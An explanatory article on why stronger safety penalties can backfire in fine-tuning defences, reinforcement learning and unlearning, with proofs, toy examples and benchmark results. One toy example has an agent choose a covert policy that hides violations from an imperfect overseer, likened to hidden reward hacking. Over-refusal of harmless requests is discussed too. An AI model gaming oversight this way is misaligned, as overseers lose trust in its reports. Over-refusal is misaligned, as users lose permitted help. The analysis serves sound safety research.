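# When a stronger safety penalty makes the safety metric worse

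## What does it mean for a safety penalty to backfire?

A safety penalty is a term that developers add to a machine-learning model's training objective so that unsafe behaviour, or a measurable proxy for it, worsens the model's training score. A coefficient, usually written λ (lambda), sets the penalty's strength. Increasing λ often makes the model safer but somewhat less useful, as developers expect, but it can also make the model less safe. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a penalty intended to keep a language model safe when customers later retrain it on their own data. In two runs that differed only in λ, the share of unsafe answers to malicious requests was 5.2% at λ = 20 and 77.2% at λ = 100.

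### The penalised objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a language model) that determine its output. The objective, also called the loss, is a formula that scores the current parameters against the training data, and lower is better. The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. Each step finds the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, then moves them a little in the opposite direction. Training usually takes thousands of these steps. Because the method uses only the local slope, it isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss.

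A safety penalty turns the objective into a sum:

L(w) = f(w) + λ P(w)

Here w stands for the parameters, f(w) is the task loss, which measures how badly the model does its main job, and P(w) is the penalised quantity, the number that the penalty term computes. One step of gradient descent becomes

w_new = w − η (∇f(w) + λ ∇P(w))

where ∇ denotes the gradient and η, the learning rate, scales the step. At λ = 0 the penalty drops out. At a very large λ the task term hardly affects the direction of the step, and in plain gradient descent the steps get longer as well.

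In Booster the main job is refusing. The task loss is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The penalty draws on another dataset, in which harmful requests come with harmful answers. If h(w) is the loss on that dataset, then

P(w) = h(w) − h(w − α g)

where g is the gradient of h scaled to length one and α is the size of a simulated training step. P is therefore the amount by which one step of training on harmful data would reduce the harmful loss. A model with a small P should be slow to pick up harmful behaviour from a customer's data.

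That later retraining is an example of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Penalties are also common in reinforcement learning, where a model (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The designer subtracts the penalty from this reward, which is equivalent to adding it to a loss.

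### What training penalises and what a test measures

Training penalises one quantity, but researchers judge the finished model by another, the safety metric, which they normally compute on examples held out of training. Booster uses the harmful score, which is the share of answers that a classifier labels unsafe when the model responds to 1,000 unseen malicious instructions. It measures this after fine-tuning the model for 20 passes through 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. So the penalty concerns a single simulated step of harmful training, while the metric reflects what the model writes after a couple of thousand real fine-tuning steps. The objective doesn't force the two to move together, though it is reasonable to hope that they will.

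The quantity a penalty targets can stay nearly constant while the safety metric gets much worse. Several defences penalise drift, the distance that fine-tuning moves a model's internal representations (the lists of numbers a network computes while producing an answer). *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a different defence, tracked both drift and harmful score through a training run. Between step 120 and step 480, drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

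A strength curve plots the safety metric against the penalty strength λ, with everything else held fixed. Plotting the penalty P against λ is also useful, but it shows whether training reduced P, not whether the model became safe.

### Four shapes of curve

Take harmful score as the metric, so that a falling curve means a safer model.

The simplest curve falls across the whole tested range. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found nearly this pattern in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where they mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests, into 20,000 ordinary training instructions. The more safety examples they added, the less often the model went along with physically dangerous instructions. They did not go past 2,000, so their results don't show whether the improvement would continue, and they said they were certain that some larger amount would compromise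 the model.

Other curves fall and then level off. The defence in Safety Anchor penalises changes to the model's last internal state before it picks a word, on a handful of risky prompts. The harmful score was 67.8% with no penalty, 5.8% at λ = 50, 7.2% at λ = 100 and 4.1% at λ = 200, so raising λ past 50 made little difference. With about 1,000 test prompts, chance alone can easily produce the 1.4-point rise between λ = 50 and λ = 100, so it is not evidence that the curve turns upward.

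A reversal is a range of penalty strengths over which a stronger penalty makes the safety metric worse. The curve falls to its lowest point, the turning point, and then rises. A reversal is partial while the result is still better than training with no penalty, and full once it is worse. In the Booster sweep, the metric is 27.0% without a penalty, so the reversal is partial at λ = 50 (23.4%) and full at λ = 100 (77.2%).

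The distinction matters in practice because a developer who overshoots into a partial reversal loses some of the penalty's benefit, while one who overshoots into a full reversal would have done better without the penalty. Telling the two apart requires a run at zero strength, which not every sweep includes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, trained a small language model on pairs of answers at eight settings of a safety penalty C, from 5 to 50. The share of harmless responses was highest at C = 30 and dropped from C = 40 upwards. That is a reversal, but without a run at C = 0 we can't tell whether it is partial or full. Even a C = 0 run would have needed careful interpretation, because some safety pressure would remain from the method's relabelling of the training pairs so that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one.

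### Why this is not the usual trade-off

Most discussion of penalty strength concerns the trade-off between safety and performance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the standard account for reinforcement learning agents penalised for disturbing their surroundings. If the penalty strength λ is too small, the side effects may remain, and if it is too large, the agent is too restricted to do its job well. On this account, a large λ is safe even when it hurts performance.

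*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has a clear example of the familiar pattern, in which safety goes up and usefulness goes down. When λ moved between 3 and 10 during training, many of the model's responses to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around its safeguards) stayed unsafe. When λ was fixed at 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many scored poorly on helpfulness. The comparison changes both the size of λ and whether it moves, so we can't tell how much of the safety gain came from size.

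In a reversal, safety goes down, but usefulness may not change. The Booster models at λ = 20 and λ = 100 scored 93.5% and 93.6% on the customer's task, classifying the sentiment of sentences. A developer who checked only task accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong with the λ = 100 model.

A penalty that backfires also undermines a common way of tuning its weight, λ. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* says that designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does what they want. This is cautious only if high values are safe. If safety gets worse at high λ, the search starts with some of the most dangerous models in the range.

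Over-refusal is easier to mistake for a reversal because it is also a visible fault caused by too much safety training. A model over-refuses when it rejects harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 safe questions, such as where one can shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of the questions. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Its answers to malicious requests were still much safer than those of the model trained with no safety examples, so the safety metric had improved and this was not a reversal.

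A model that refuses everything gets a perfect harmful score, so the score alone cannot reveal over-refusal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic to compare two defences with similar resistance to harmful requests. The undefended model refused 53% of the prompts, one defended model refused 66%, and the other refused 99%. These results fit the view in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) that stronger safety training can cause exaggerated refusal as a side effect. The side effect does not seem inevitable, since the defence in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) raised over-refusal slightly in one model and left it level or slightly lower in the rest.

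### The forms that strength takes

Penalty strength is often set by a coefficient, λ, but the same value of λ means different things in different papers. Safety Anchor's default of 50 multiplies a squared distance between internal states, while Booster's default of 5 multiplies a difference between two losses, so we can't tell from these values which defence applies the stronger penalty. A method can also have more than one coefficient. *Antibody* (2026) adds two penalties to its task loss, each with its own weight, and recalculates one of the weights at every training step.

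Strength can also be the size of an attack that the developer simulates during training. In adversarial training, for example, the model learns from inputs altered to fool it, and the developer sets how large the alterations may be. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses a penalty closely related to Booster's and has both kinds of setting. The length of the simulated harmful step is set by ε, and λ sets how much the result counts. Raising λ only gives the measurement more weight, while raising ε changes what is measured, because the penalty is then based on a longer harmful step.

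In Nguyen and colleagues' derivation, the penalty C starts as a coefficient in the model's reward, which is an answer's helpfulness minus C if the answer is unsafe. In the simplest version of their training loss, the same C becomes a margin, or required gap. It is the lead that a safe answer must gain over an unsafe one, relative to where the model started, before the loss on that pair becomes small.

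Developers can also train against the unsafe behaviour for more steps, or apply the penalty to more of the network's layers. Training for more steps gives the penalty more time to take effect, but it also extends every other part of training. Applying the penalty to more layers leaves fewer places in the network free to change.

Each of these settings can be plotted on a horizontal axis that runs from no penalty to more pressure, and the curve can change direction along any of them. It is therefore fair to compare the shapes of the curves, but the scales are unrelated, so a turning point at C = 30 in one method doesn't show where to stop increasing λ in another.

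### Three causes

A short proof shows that if training found the true minimum of the objective, a larger λ could never leave the penalised quantity higher. So if a larger λ makes the safety metric worse, either training missed the minimum or the safety metric does not track the penalised quantity.

Optimisation instability means that training diverges, oscillates or stalls, and so fails to minimise its objective. In an example from outside safety, *MonoM* (2025) trains models to estimate how many rows a database query will return, with a penalty on estimates that shrink when the query gets broader. The penalty term fell over the first 20 passes through the data at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but not at λ = 10. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related hazard in their loss, where C is in an exponent. A large C makes one factor explode or vanish, and the gradients degenerate as a result.

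Representational damage occurs when the penalty destroys internal features that the model needs to behave safely. For example, a model that can no longer recognise a dangerous request has no basis for refusing it.

Evasion means that training lowers the penalised quantity by moving the unsafe behaviour somewhere the penalty does not measure. Safety Anchor shows how this can happen in a 32-layer network. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the harmful score was 67.8% with no penalty, but rose to 76.8% when the penalty held layer 2 in place. It was 55.9% when the penalty held layer 30 and 5.8% when it held layer 32. The paper attributes the high scores to later layers rebuilding the harmful output. The layer 32 result fits this explanation, because no later layer remained to rebuild it.

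## Could a stronger penalty do harm if training worked perfectly?

Yes, the safety metric could still get worse, because perfect training doesn't ensure that the metric moves with the penalised quantity P. With perfect training, a stronger penalty can't raise P itself. The proof takes a few lines, and its assumptions are a good guide to what has gone wrong when a real curve reverses.

### The proof

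Take two penalty strengths, λ₁ and a larger λ₂. Let w₁ be the parameters that give the lowest possible value of f + λ₁P, and let w₂ be the parameters that give the lowest possible value of f + λ₂P. No parameters do better than w₁ at strength λ₁, and none do better than w₂ at strength λ₂, so

f(w₁) + λ₁P(w₁) ≤ f(w₂) + λ₁P(w₂)

f(w₂) + λ₂P(w₂) ≤ f(w₁) + λ₂P(w₁)

Add the two inequalities. The task losses cancel, and rearranging what remains gives

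(λ₂ − λ₁) P(w₂) ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁) P(w₁)

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, dividing by it gives P(w₂) ≤ P(w₁). Substituting this into the first inequality gives f(w₁) ≤ f(w₂). Raising λ therefore can't increase P or reduce the task loss, which is the usual trade-off.

The result is standard in optimisation courses. Freund (2004), in *Penalty and Barrier Methods for Constrained Optimization*, proves it as the "Penalty Lemma", and Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013), in *Lecture 16*, write out the same two inequalities and add them. Póczos and Tibshirani, in *Penalty Methods*, refer students to Luenberger and Ye's textbook, *Linear and Nonlinear Programming*. In all of these sources, the penalty is zero when a constraint holds and positive when it doesn't, but the argument works for any P. Neither f nor P has to be smooth or have only one low point, so the argument applies to neural networks too.

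Freund also shows that if the functions are continuous and λ grows without limit, any point that the exact minimisers converge to solves the original constrained problem. In theory, then, a developer whose model still breaks a rule should keep increasing λ.

### What the proof assumes

The argument relies on w₁ and w₂ being exact global minima, whereas a real training run ends wherever gradient descent stops. It also relies on both runs using the same f and the same P, computed on the same data. The conclusion is about P, so it applies to the safety metric only if the metric is P, measured on the training data, or at least always rises and falls with P.

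Every reversal must break one of these assumptions. Optimisation instability keeps training from reaching the minimum, but evasion and representational damage can both happen at an exact minimum. If destroying the features behind safe behaviour is the way to reduce P that least increases the rest of the loss, perfect training will destroy them. A model can also behave well on its training data and badly on new requests.

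The proof covers only strengths that multiply a fixed penalty. A developer who enlarges a simulated attack changes the penalty P itself, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to training for more steps, which changes how close a run gets to the minimum without moving the minimum.

Where the proof applies, it rules out some explanations. If a model exactly maximised helpfulness minus C times its chance of giving an unsafe answer, raising C could never increase that chance. The drop in harmless responses that Nguyen and colleagues found from C = 40 upwards must therefore have come from imperfect training or from a mismatch between what they trained for and what they measured. If P on the training data rises with λ, at least one run missed its minimum.

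### When training misses the minimum

Even a model with a single parameter w can produce a large reversal. Suppose the task loss is f(w) = ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the penalty is P(w) = ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. The exact minimum of f + λP is at w = 1/(1 + λ), so as λ rises, the minimum moves steadily towards zero and P falls with it.

Suppose we run gradient descent for 50 steps from w = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of the objective is (1 + λ)w − 1, and each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.1(1 + λ). At λ = 18 the multiplier is −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands slightly closer to it. At λ = 19 the multiplier is −1, and w alternates between 1 and −0.9 until training ends. At λ = 20 the multiplier is −1.1, so each step lands further away.

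| λ | P at the exact minimum | P after 50 steps, learning rate 0.1 | P after 50 steps, learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 18 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 19 | 0.0013 | 0.5 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 0.0011 | 6,255 | 0.0011 |

This is a full reversal, since P would have stayed at 0.5 with no penalty. It comes from the learning rate, not the objective. In this example, gradient descent diverges whenever the learning rate is more than 2/(1 + λ), so a learning rate that works at one penalty strength can fail at a higher one. Halving the learning rate removes the reversal from the table, but it would return above λ = 39.

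The same limit applies to large networks, with 1 + λ replaced by the objective's curvature, which is how fast its slope changes. Raising λ increases the penalty's contribution to the curvature. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) account for this in their theory by using smaller steps for stronger penalties. They trained reinforcement learning agents to explore as widely as possible within a safety constraint. In a small grid world, violations fell steadily as the penalty rose across several orders of magnitude, at both learning rates they tried.

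That steady fall required long training at high penalty strengths, however. Training needed about 2,200 epochs to converge at a strength of 0.005, 5,000 at a strength of 1 and 10,000 at a strength of 100. If Wolf and colleagues had stopped every run at 5,000 epochs, they would have compared converged models at low strengths with models at high strengths that had not yet reached their minimum.

Noise can also make the safety metric worse as λ rises, even when λ is far too small to make training diverge. Developers estimate gradients from small batches of data, and λ multiplies the error in the penalty's gradient as well as the gradient itself. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, raise this objection to an earlier safe reinforcement learning method that depends on large penalty coefficients. The one-parameter model shows the effect when the learning rate is cut to 0.01 and random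 errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 are added to the slope of P. The long-run average of P is then 0.0044 at λ = 10, 0.0014 at λ = 30 and 0.0051 at λ = 100. Training would not diverge until λ = 199.

### How Adam changes the failure

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, not with plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, then multiplies by the learning rate to get the step. As *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out, this makes Adam insensitive to the scale of the gradients. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, so does the number that Adam divides by, and the step stays about the same. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues,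 2023) derives a partial version of this invariance for models that learn several tasks at once.

A large λ therefore doesn't lengthen Adam's steps as it does those of plain gradient descent. In the one-parameter example, plain gradient descent leaves w at 112 when λ = 20, but 50 Adam steps of about 0.1 each could not move it that far.

Instead, the penalty leaves the task little influence on the update. Adam rescales the sum of the task and penalty gradients, so if the penalty's contribution is a hundred times the task's, the task determines only about a hundredth of the step. Beyond a certain strength, raising λ further barely changes the update, and the model is in effect training on the penalty alone. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the model can still learn the task at normal speed through parameters that the penalty hardly affects.

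Whether this harms safety depends on what the task loss trains the model to do. If the main task is unrelated to safety, the model becomes less useful and P stays low. In Booster, the task loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so a penalty that outweighs it would weaken the safe behaviour the penalty is meant to protect.

Adam doesn't guarantee an exact minimum either, although it can get closer. Elich and colleagues reran a toy problem whose objective is the plain sum of two losses. Gradient descent did not bring all three starting points to the global minimum within 100,000 steps at any of five learning rates. Adam did at the higher learning rates tested, but not at 0.001. Changing the optimiser can therefore change the shape of a strength curve, even if the objective and the data stay the same.

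### When training succeeds and the violations move

Suppose training is perfect, so a reinforcement learning agent adopts whichever of three policies (rules for choosing actions) earns the highest reward after the penalty. An overseer subtracts λ from the reward for each violation it sees, but it misses some.

| Policy | Task reward | Visible violations | Total violations | Reward after penalty |
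|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 − λ |
| Covert | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Honest | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

As λ rises past 1, the highest-earning policy changes from the careless one to the covert one. Visible violations fall from one to zero, as the proof requires, but total violations double. The honest policy never earns the most, because the covert policy earns two points more and neither incurs a penalty. Raising λ from 2 to 2,000 would make no difference. Hidden reward hacking, in which a model games its reward where its overseer can't see, has this structure.

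Better measurement can keep the agent from choosing the covert policy, which a larger λ can't do. If the overseer could count every violation, the three rewards would be 10 − λ, 9 − 2λ and 7. The agent would be careless up to λ = 3 and honest above it, and the covert policy would never earn the highest reward.

With partial detection, total violations can rise before they fall to zero. If the overseer catches a tenth of the hidden violations, the covert policy incurs an average penalty of 0.2λ. The agent is then careless below λ = 1.25, covert between 1.25 and 10, and honest above 10, so total violations go from one to two to zero. A developer who tested strengths up to 8 would see only the rise and might reasonably conclude that strong penalties backfire, even though strengths just outside the tested range would have eliminated violations.

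Unlike the example, real training doesn't choose from a list of policies. It may produce the covert policy only after a long search, or never. Imperfect training can therefore be safer than perfect training when the penalty measures the wrong thing.

### Training data and test data

A model can also reach the exact minimum on its training data and still do badly on new data, even if P measures the right behaviour. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trains networks to edit other networks so that they meet requirements such as fairness. One of its search methods finds exactly optimal trade-offs during training, but the paper notes that they may not be optimal on validation and test data.

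Replacing the penalty with a hard limit doesn't solve the problem, because a model can meet the limit during development and break it in use. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) accept this, although they argue for hard limits in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. They add that penalties don't necessarily generalise any better.

This gap can cause a reversal only if a stronger penalty widens it. Suppose a model can learn to refuse in two ways. One is a general rule for spotting dangerous requests, which has a task loss of 1.0 and lets through 4% of the dangerous requests in the training data and 5% of new ones. The other is memorising the dangerous training requests, which has a task loss of 1.2 and lets through none of them but 30% of new ones. The objective is the task loss plus λP, where P is the share of dangerous training requests that get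 through. That gives 1.0 + 0.04λ for the general rule and 1.2 for memorising, so memorising has the lower objective when λ is above 5. Switching to it reduces P from 4% to zero but raises the failure rate on new requests from 5% to 30%.

Computing P on requests held out of training would reveal this, because held-out P would rise along with the safety metric. In the three-policy example, by contrast, visible violations stay at zero no matter how many new situations the overseer checks.

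In a large network, the exact minimum may not depend on λ. If some set of parameters gives both the lowest possible task loss and the lowest possible penalty on the training data, it minimises the objective at every λ. Many sets of parameters may do this, and λ can still affect which one gradient descent finds. The resulting networks may all behave the same on the training data but differently on other inputs.

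### When a small change in λ causes a jump

The combinations of task loss and penalty that a model can achieve determine whether raising λ moves it smoothly from useful to safe, as developers often assume. Each achievable model is a point on a graph with the penalty P on the horizontal axis and the task loss f on the vertical. The Pareto front is the set of achievable points where neither P nor f can be lowered without raising the other. Minimising f + λP is equivalent to moving a straight line of slope −λ up from the bottom left until it first touches an achievable point.

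If the front curves in towards the bottom left (a convex front), changing λ tilts the line and moves the touching point along the front. If the front bulges the other way (a concave front), the line touches it only at one of its two ends. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) uses this picture to explain why adjusting a coefficient sometimes yields only two kinds of model, each neglecting one of the losses.

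Ramirez and colleagues adapt their example to make it easy to check. Let the task loss be f(w) = cos w and the penalty be P(w) = sin w, with w between 0 and π/2. For any λ below 1, the exact minimum of f + λP is at w = π/2, where P is 1. For any λ above 1, it is at w = 0, where P is 0. A developer who wanted P = 0.5 couldn't get it with any λ. Halfway between, at w = π/4, the task loss and penalty are each about 0.71, so at λ = 1 the objective is about 1.41, compared with 1 at either end.

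Trying more values of λ doesn't help. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) also finds that the weighted sum switches between the two ends of a concave front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which covers the design of physical structures, concludes that extra samples can't overcome this limitation. It also shows that several convex pieces can join into a front that isn't convex.

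P still falls as λ passes 1, so the jump is not a reversal of P. But a jump can change the model's behaviour greatly, as in the three-policy example, where hidden violations appear suddenly at λ = 1. It also makes results depend on where training starts. In the cosine example, gradient descent with small steps ends at w = 0 if it starts below a boundary and at w = π/2 if it starts above it. The boundary is w = 1.11 at λ = 2 and w = 1.25 at λ = 3. A run at λ = 2 that starts from w = 0.5 ends with P = 0, while a run at λ = 3 that starts from w = 1.3 ends with P = 1. The stronger penalty appears to have backfired, and neither run looks unstable because both converge smoothly. If both had started from the same point, the run at λ = 3 could not have ended with the higher P.

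It is hard to know how often this matters in practice. Degrave and Korshunova think most fronts mix convex and concave stretches, but they also say nobody can plot the front for a realistic network. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier, aiming for it to give one class an average probability of 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have hit the target, so the jump may be a steep stretch of the curve rather than a true gap. In a bias-reduction experiment, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* found that a weighted sum traced much the same front as a method that can reach concave regions, though the weighted sum took more searching.

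Letting an algorithm adjust λ during training is not enough to reach the missing compromises. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova did this on a concave front and found that the constraint had no effect in some runs. Ramirez and colleagues damped the adjustments to λ in the cosine example, and their method then reached the required value of P at every level they tested.

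## Can pushing harder on unlearning expose the data it should erase?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as someone's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions that would help someone make a weapon. The texts to remove are called the forget set, and the texts the model should still know are called the retain set. The surest method is to retrain the model without the forget set, but that is too expensive for a large language model, so developers adjust the existing one. For small test cases, researchers do retrain a model and use it as the standard that an unlearned model should match.

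Pushing unlearning too hard can make a model respond so abnormally to a text that an outsider can tell the text was in the training data, even if the model no longer recites it.

### Gradient ascent and why it collapses

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gives the text's words a low probability. Ordinary training lowers this loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. The penalised quantity is therefore

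P(w) = −(loss on the forget set)

If the developer adds a task loss f(w), it is usually the loss on the retain set. The penalty's strength is either its weight relative to f or the number of steps.

P has no lowest value, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the forgotten text approaches zero. In general the whole objective then has no minimum either, so the proof that a stronger penalty can't raise P doesn't apply. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Even after the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, each step moves its parameters about as far as before, so their distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. A smaller learning rate only delays this, whereas it can prevent the step-size instability in the one-parameter example.

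A language model uses the same parameters for every text, so this drift soon damages its output on other texts too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model's usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even with methods that also trained on retain data.

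Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a replacement. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Take β = 0.1, a common choice, and an answer of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token becomes 2.5 times less likely, r is about 10⁻²⁰ and the weight is about 0.02, so the push has nearly stopped. In the simple classifier, the distance from the starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

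NPO is still widely used, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent. But its loss is lowest at r = 0, where the model gives the forgotten answer zero probability, so NPO slows the fall in that probability without setting a level at which it should stop.

### Why a forgotten text can have too high a loss

Suppose a model has a loss of about 3 on news articles it has never seen and 1.5 on articles it has memorised. Someone with a copy of an article can then easily tell whether the model trained on it by measuring the loss and checking whether it is below 2.25. This is called a membership inference attack.

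Unlearning that raises the loss on a memorised article to 3 defeats the attack, because that loss is typical of unseen articles. If unlearning continues until the loss is 9, the attacker only has to change the rule to look for losses above 6. No ordinary unseen article has a loss near 9, so an article above the threshold must have been in the forget set, which tells the attacker that it was in the training data and that somebody wanted it removed.

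Researchers call this over-unlearning. Training lowered P, as the objective specified, from −1.5 to −3 and then to −9. Privacy improved as P fell to −3, then worsened as it fell to −9.

The fact that a text was in a model's training data can be sensitive even if the model never repeats a word of it. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose records helped train a model to diagnose a disease. Showing that the records were used can link the patient to that disease.

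### TOFU's test against a retrained model

Maini and colleagues built a benchmark called TOFU to test unlearning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained a language model on all of them. The task is to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The result is compared with a model trained only on the other authors, and it can miss that target in either direction.

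For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU computes a truth ratio. This is the model's average probability for several wrong answers divided by its probability for a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. A low ratio suggests that the model retains the answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios from the unlearned model with the distribution from the retrained one. It measures the largest gap, D, between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the underlying distributions were the same. TOFU calls this p-value the forget quality. Higher is better, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

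The score falls both when a model still prefers the right answers and when its ratios have moved past those of the retrained model.

Forget quality scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable, because the score depends on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as 2 exp(−nD²), where D is the gap and n is the number of questions in the forget set. A gap of 0.2 therefore gives a forget quality of about 0.40 on the 1% task, which has 40 questions, and about 0.0000002 on the 10% task, which has 400. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also found that the result depends heavily on which wording of the right answer the test uses.

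Within one task, though, a rise and fall in forget quality is informative. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and averaged five runs. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below 0.05 and then fell to a tiny fraction of that. Adding a retain loss of equal weight didn't prevent the drop. Stopping early would have helped, but they found no pattern in when to stop. With NPO, forget quality levelled off after several passes and stayed there.

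In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss on the 10% task and varied the retain loss's weight from 0 to 5. They trained with a version of Adam, so only the ratio of the retain weight to the forgetting weight matters, and raising the retain weight has the same effect as weakening the forgetting penalty. The forgetting term has a relative weight of 0.2 when the retain weight is 5 and 0.5 when it is 2. At a retain weight of 0, only the forgetting term remains.

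Forget quality improved as the relative weight on forgetting rose from 0.2 to 0.5, then got worse as the retain loss disappeared. Usefulness fell throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence structure and the usual form of an answer. A retrained model answers questions about a forgotten author fluently but with the wrong facts, so a model with damaged language doesn't resemble it. If this explanation is right, the reversal is a case of representational damage.

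The best balance also depends on how much the model has to forget. For tasks that remove 50% and 90% of the authors, Zhang and colleagues used retain weights of 5 and 12 to get forget quality above 0.05.

Forget quality can fall without the model collapsing. Maini and colleagues found that, for two methods with access to retain data, forget quality first improved while usefulness dropped sharply, then declined as usefulness recovered. They attribute this to an unstable balance between the two losses.

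### MUSE's signed leakage score

Lee and colleagues measure over-unlearning with an actual membership inference attack. The attack gives each text a score based on its loss. Their starting point is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random text from the forget set scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker can't tell the two groups apart. Near 0, forgotten texts have suspiciously low losses, and near 1, suspiciously high ones. The privacy-leakage score is

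100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Zero is ideal, a negative score means too little unlearning, and a positive score means too much.

The table gives some of their results for a model that had to forget a set of BBC news articles. All the scores except privacy leakage measure how much the model's output overlaps with the original text or the correct answer.

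| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Answering questions on them | Privacy leakage | Answering questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
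| NPO, kept close to the original on retain data | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

NPO with a retain loss looks excellent on recitation alone, scoring 1.2 when even the retrained model scores 20.8. But its leakage score is 105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, given the retrained model's AUC of 0.47. An attacker comparing a forgotten article with an unseen one would identify the forgotten one about 97% of the time, compared with more than 99% before unlearning, so the procedure has done almost nothing to hide membership. The model also still answers many questions about the articles, so the procedure removed too few of their facts, even though it suppressed their wording more than retraining would.

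Plain gradient ascent has a leakage score of only 5.2, but the resulting model is useless. The score is probably low because the model has become bad at all news articles, so the forgotten ones no longer stand out. Adding a retain loss restores normal behaviour on other articles, which makes the abnormal losses on the forgotten ones visible. A good leakage score therefore means little unless the model still works.

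Lee and colleagues compared methods and stopped each run by a fixed rule, so these runs don't show how the score changes as unlearning gets stronger. Unlearning also doesn't always overshoot. When the task was to forget the Harry Potter books, every version of gradient ascent and NPO ended with a negative score, between −24 and −44.

### RMU and a metric with only one bad side

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's internal representations, also called activations. The developer picks a layer of the network and a random direction u, a vector of length one that stays fixed. The loss is

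‖h(forget text) − c u‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation vector in the model being trained and h₀ is the same vector in the original. The first term moves activations on forget data towards a meaningless point at distance c from zero. The second keeps activations on retain data where they were, and α sets its weight. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum, because the first term is zero once the activations reach the target. Raising c moves the target further out, so it changes the penalty itself and not its weight.

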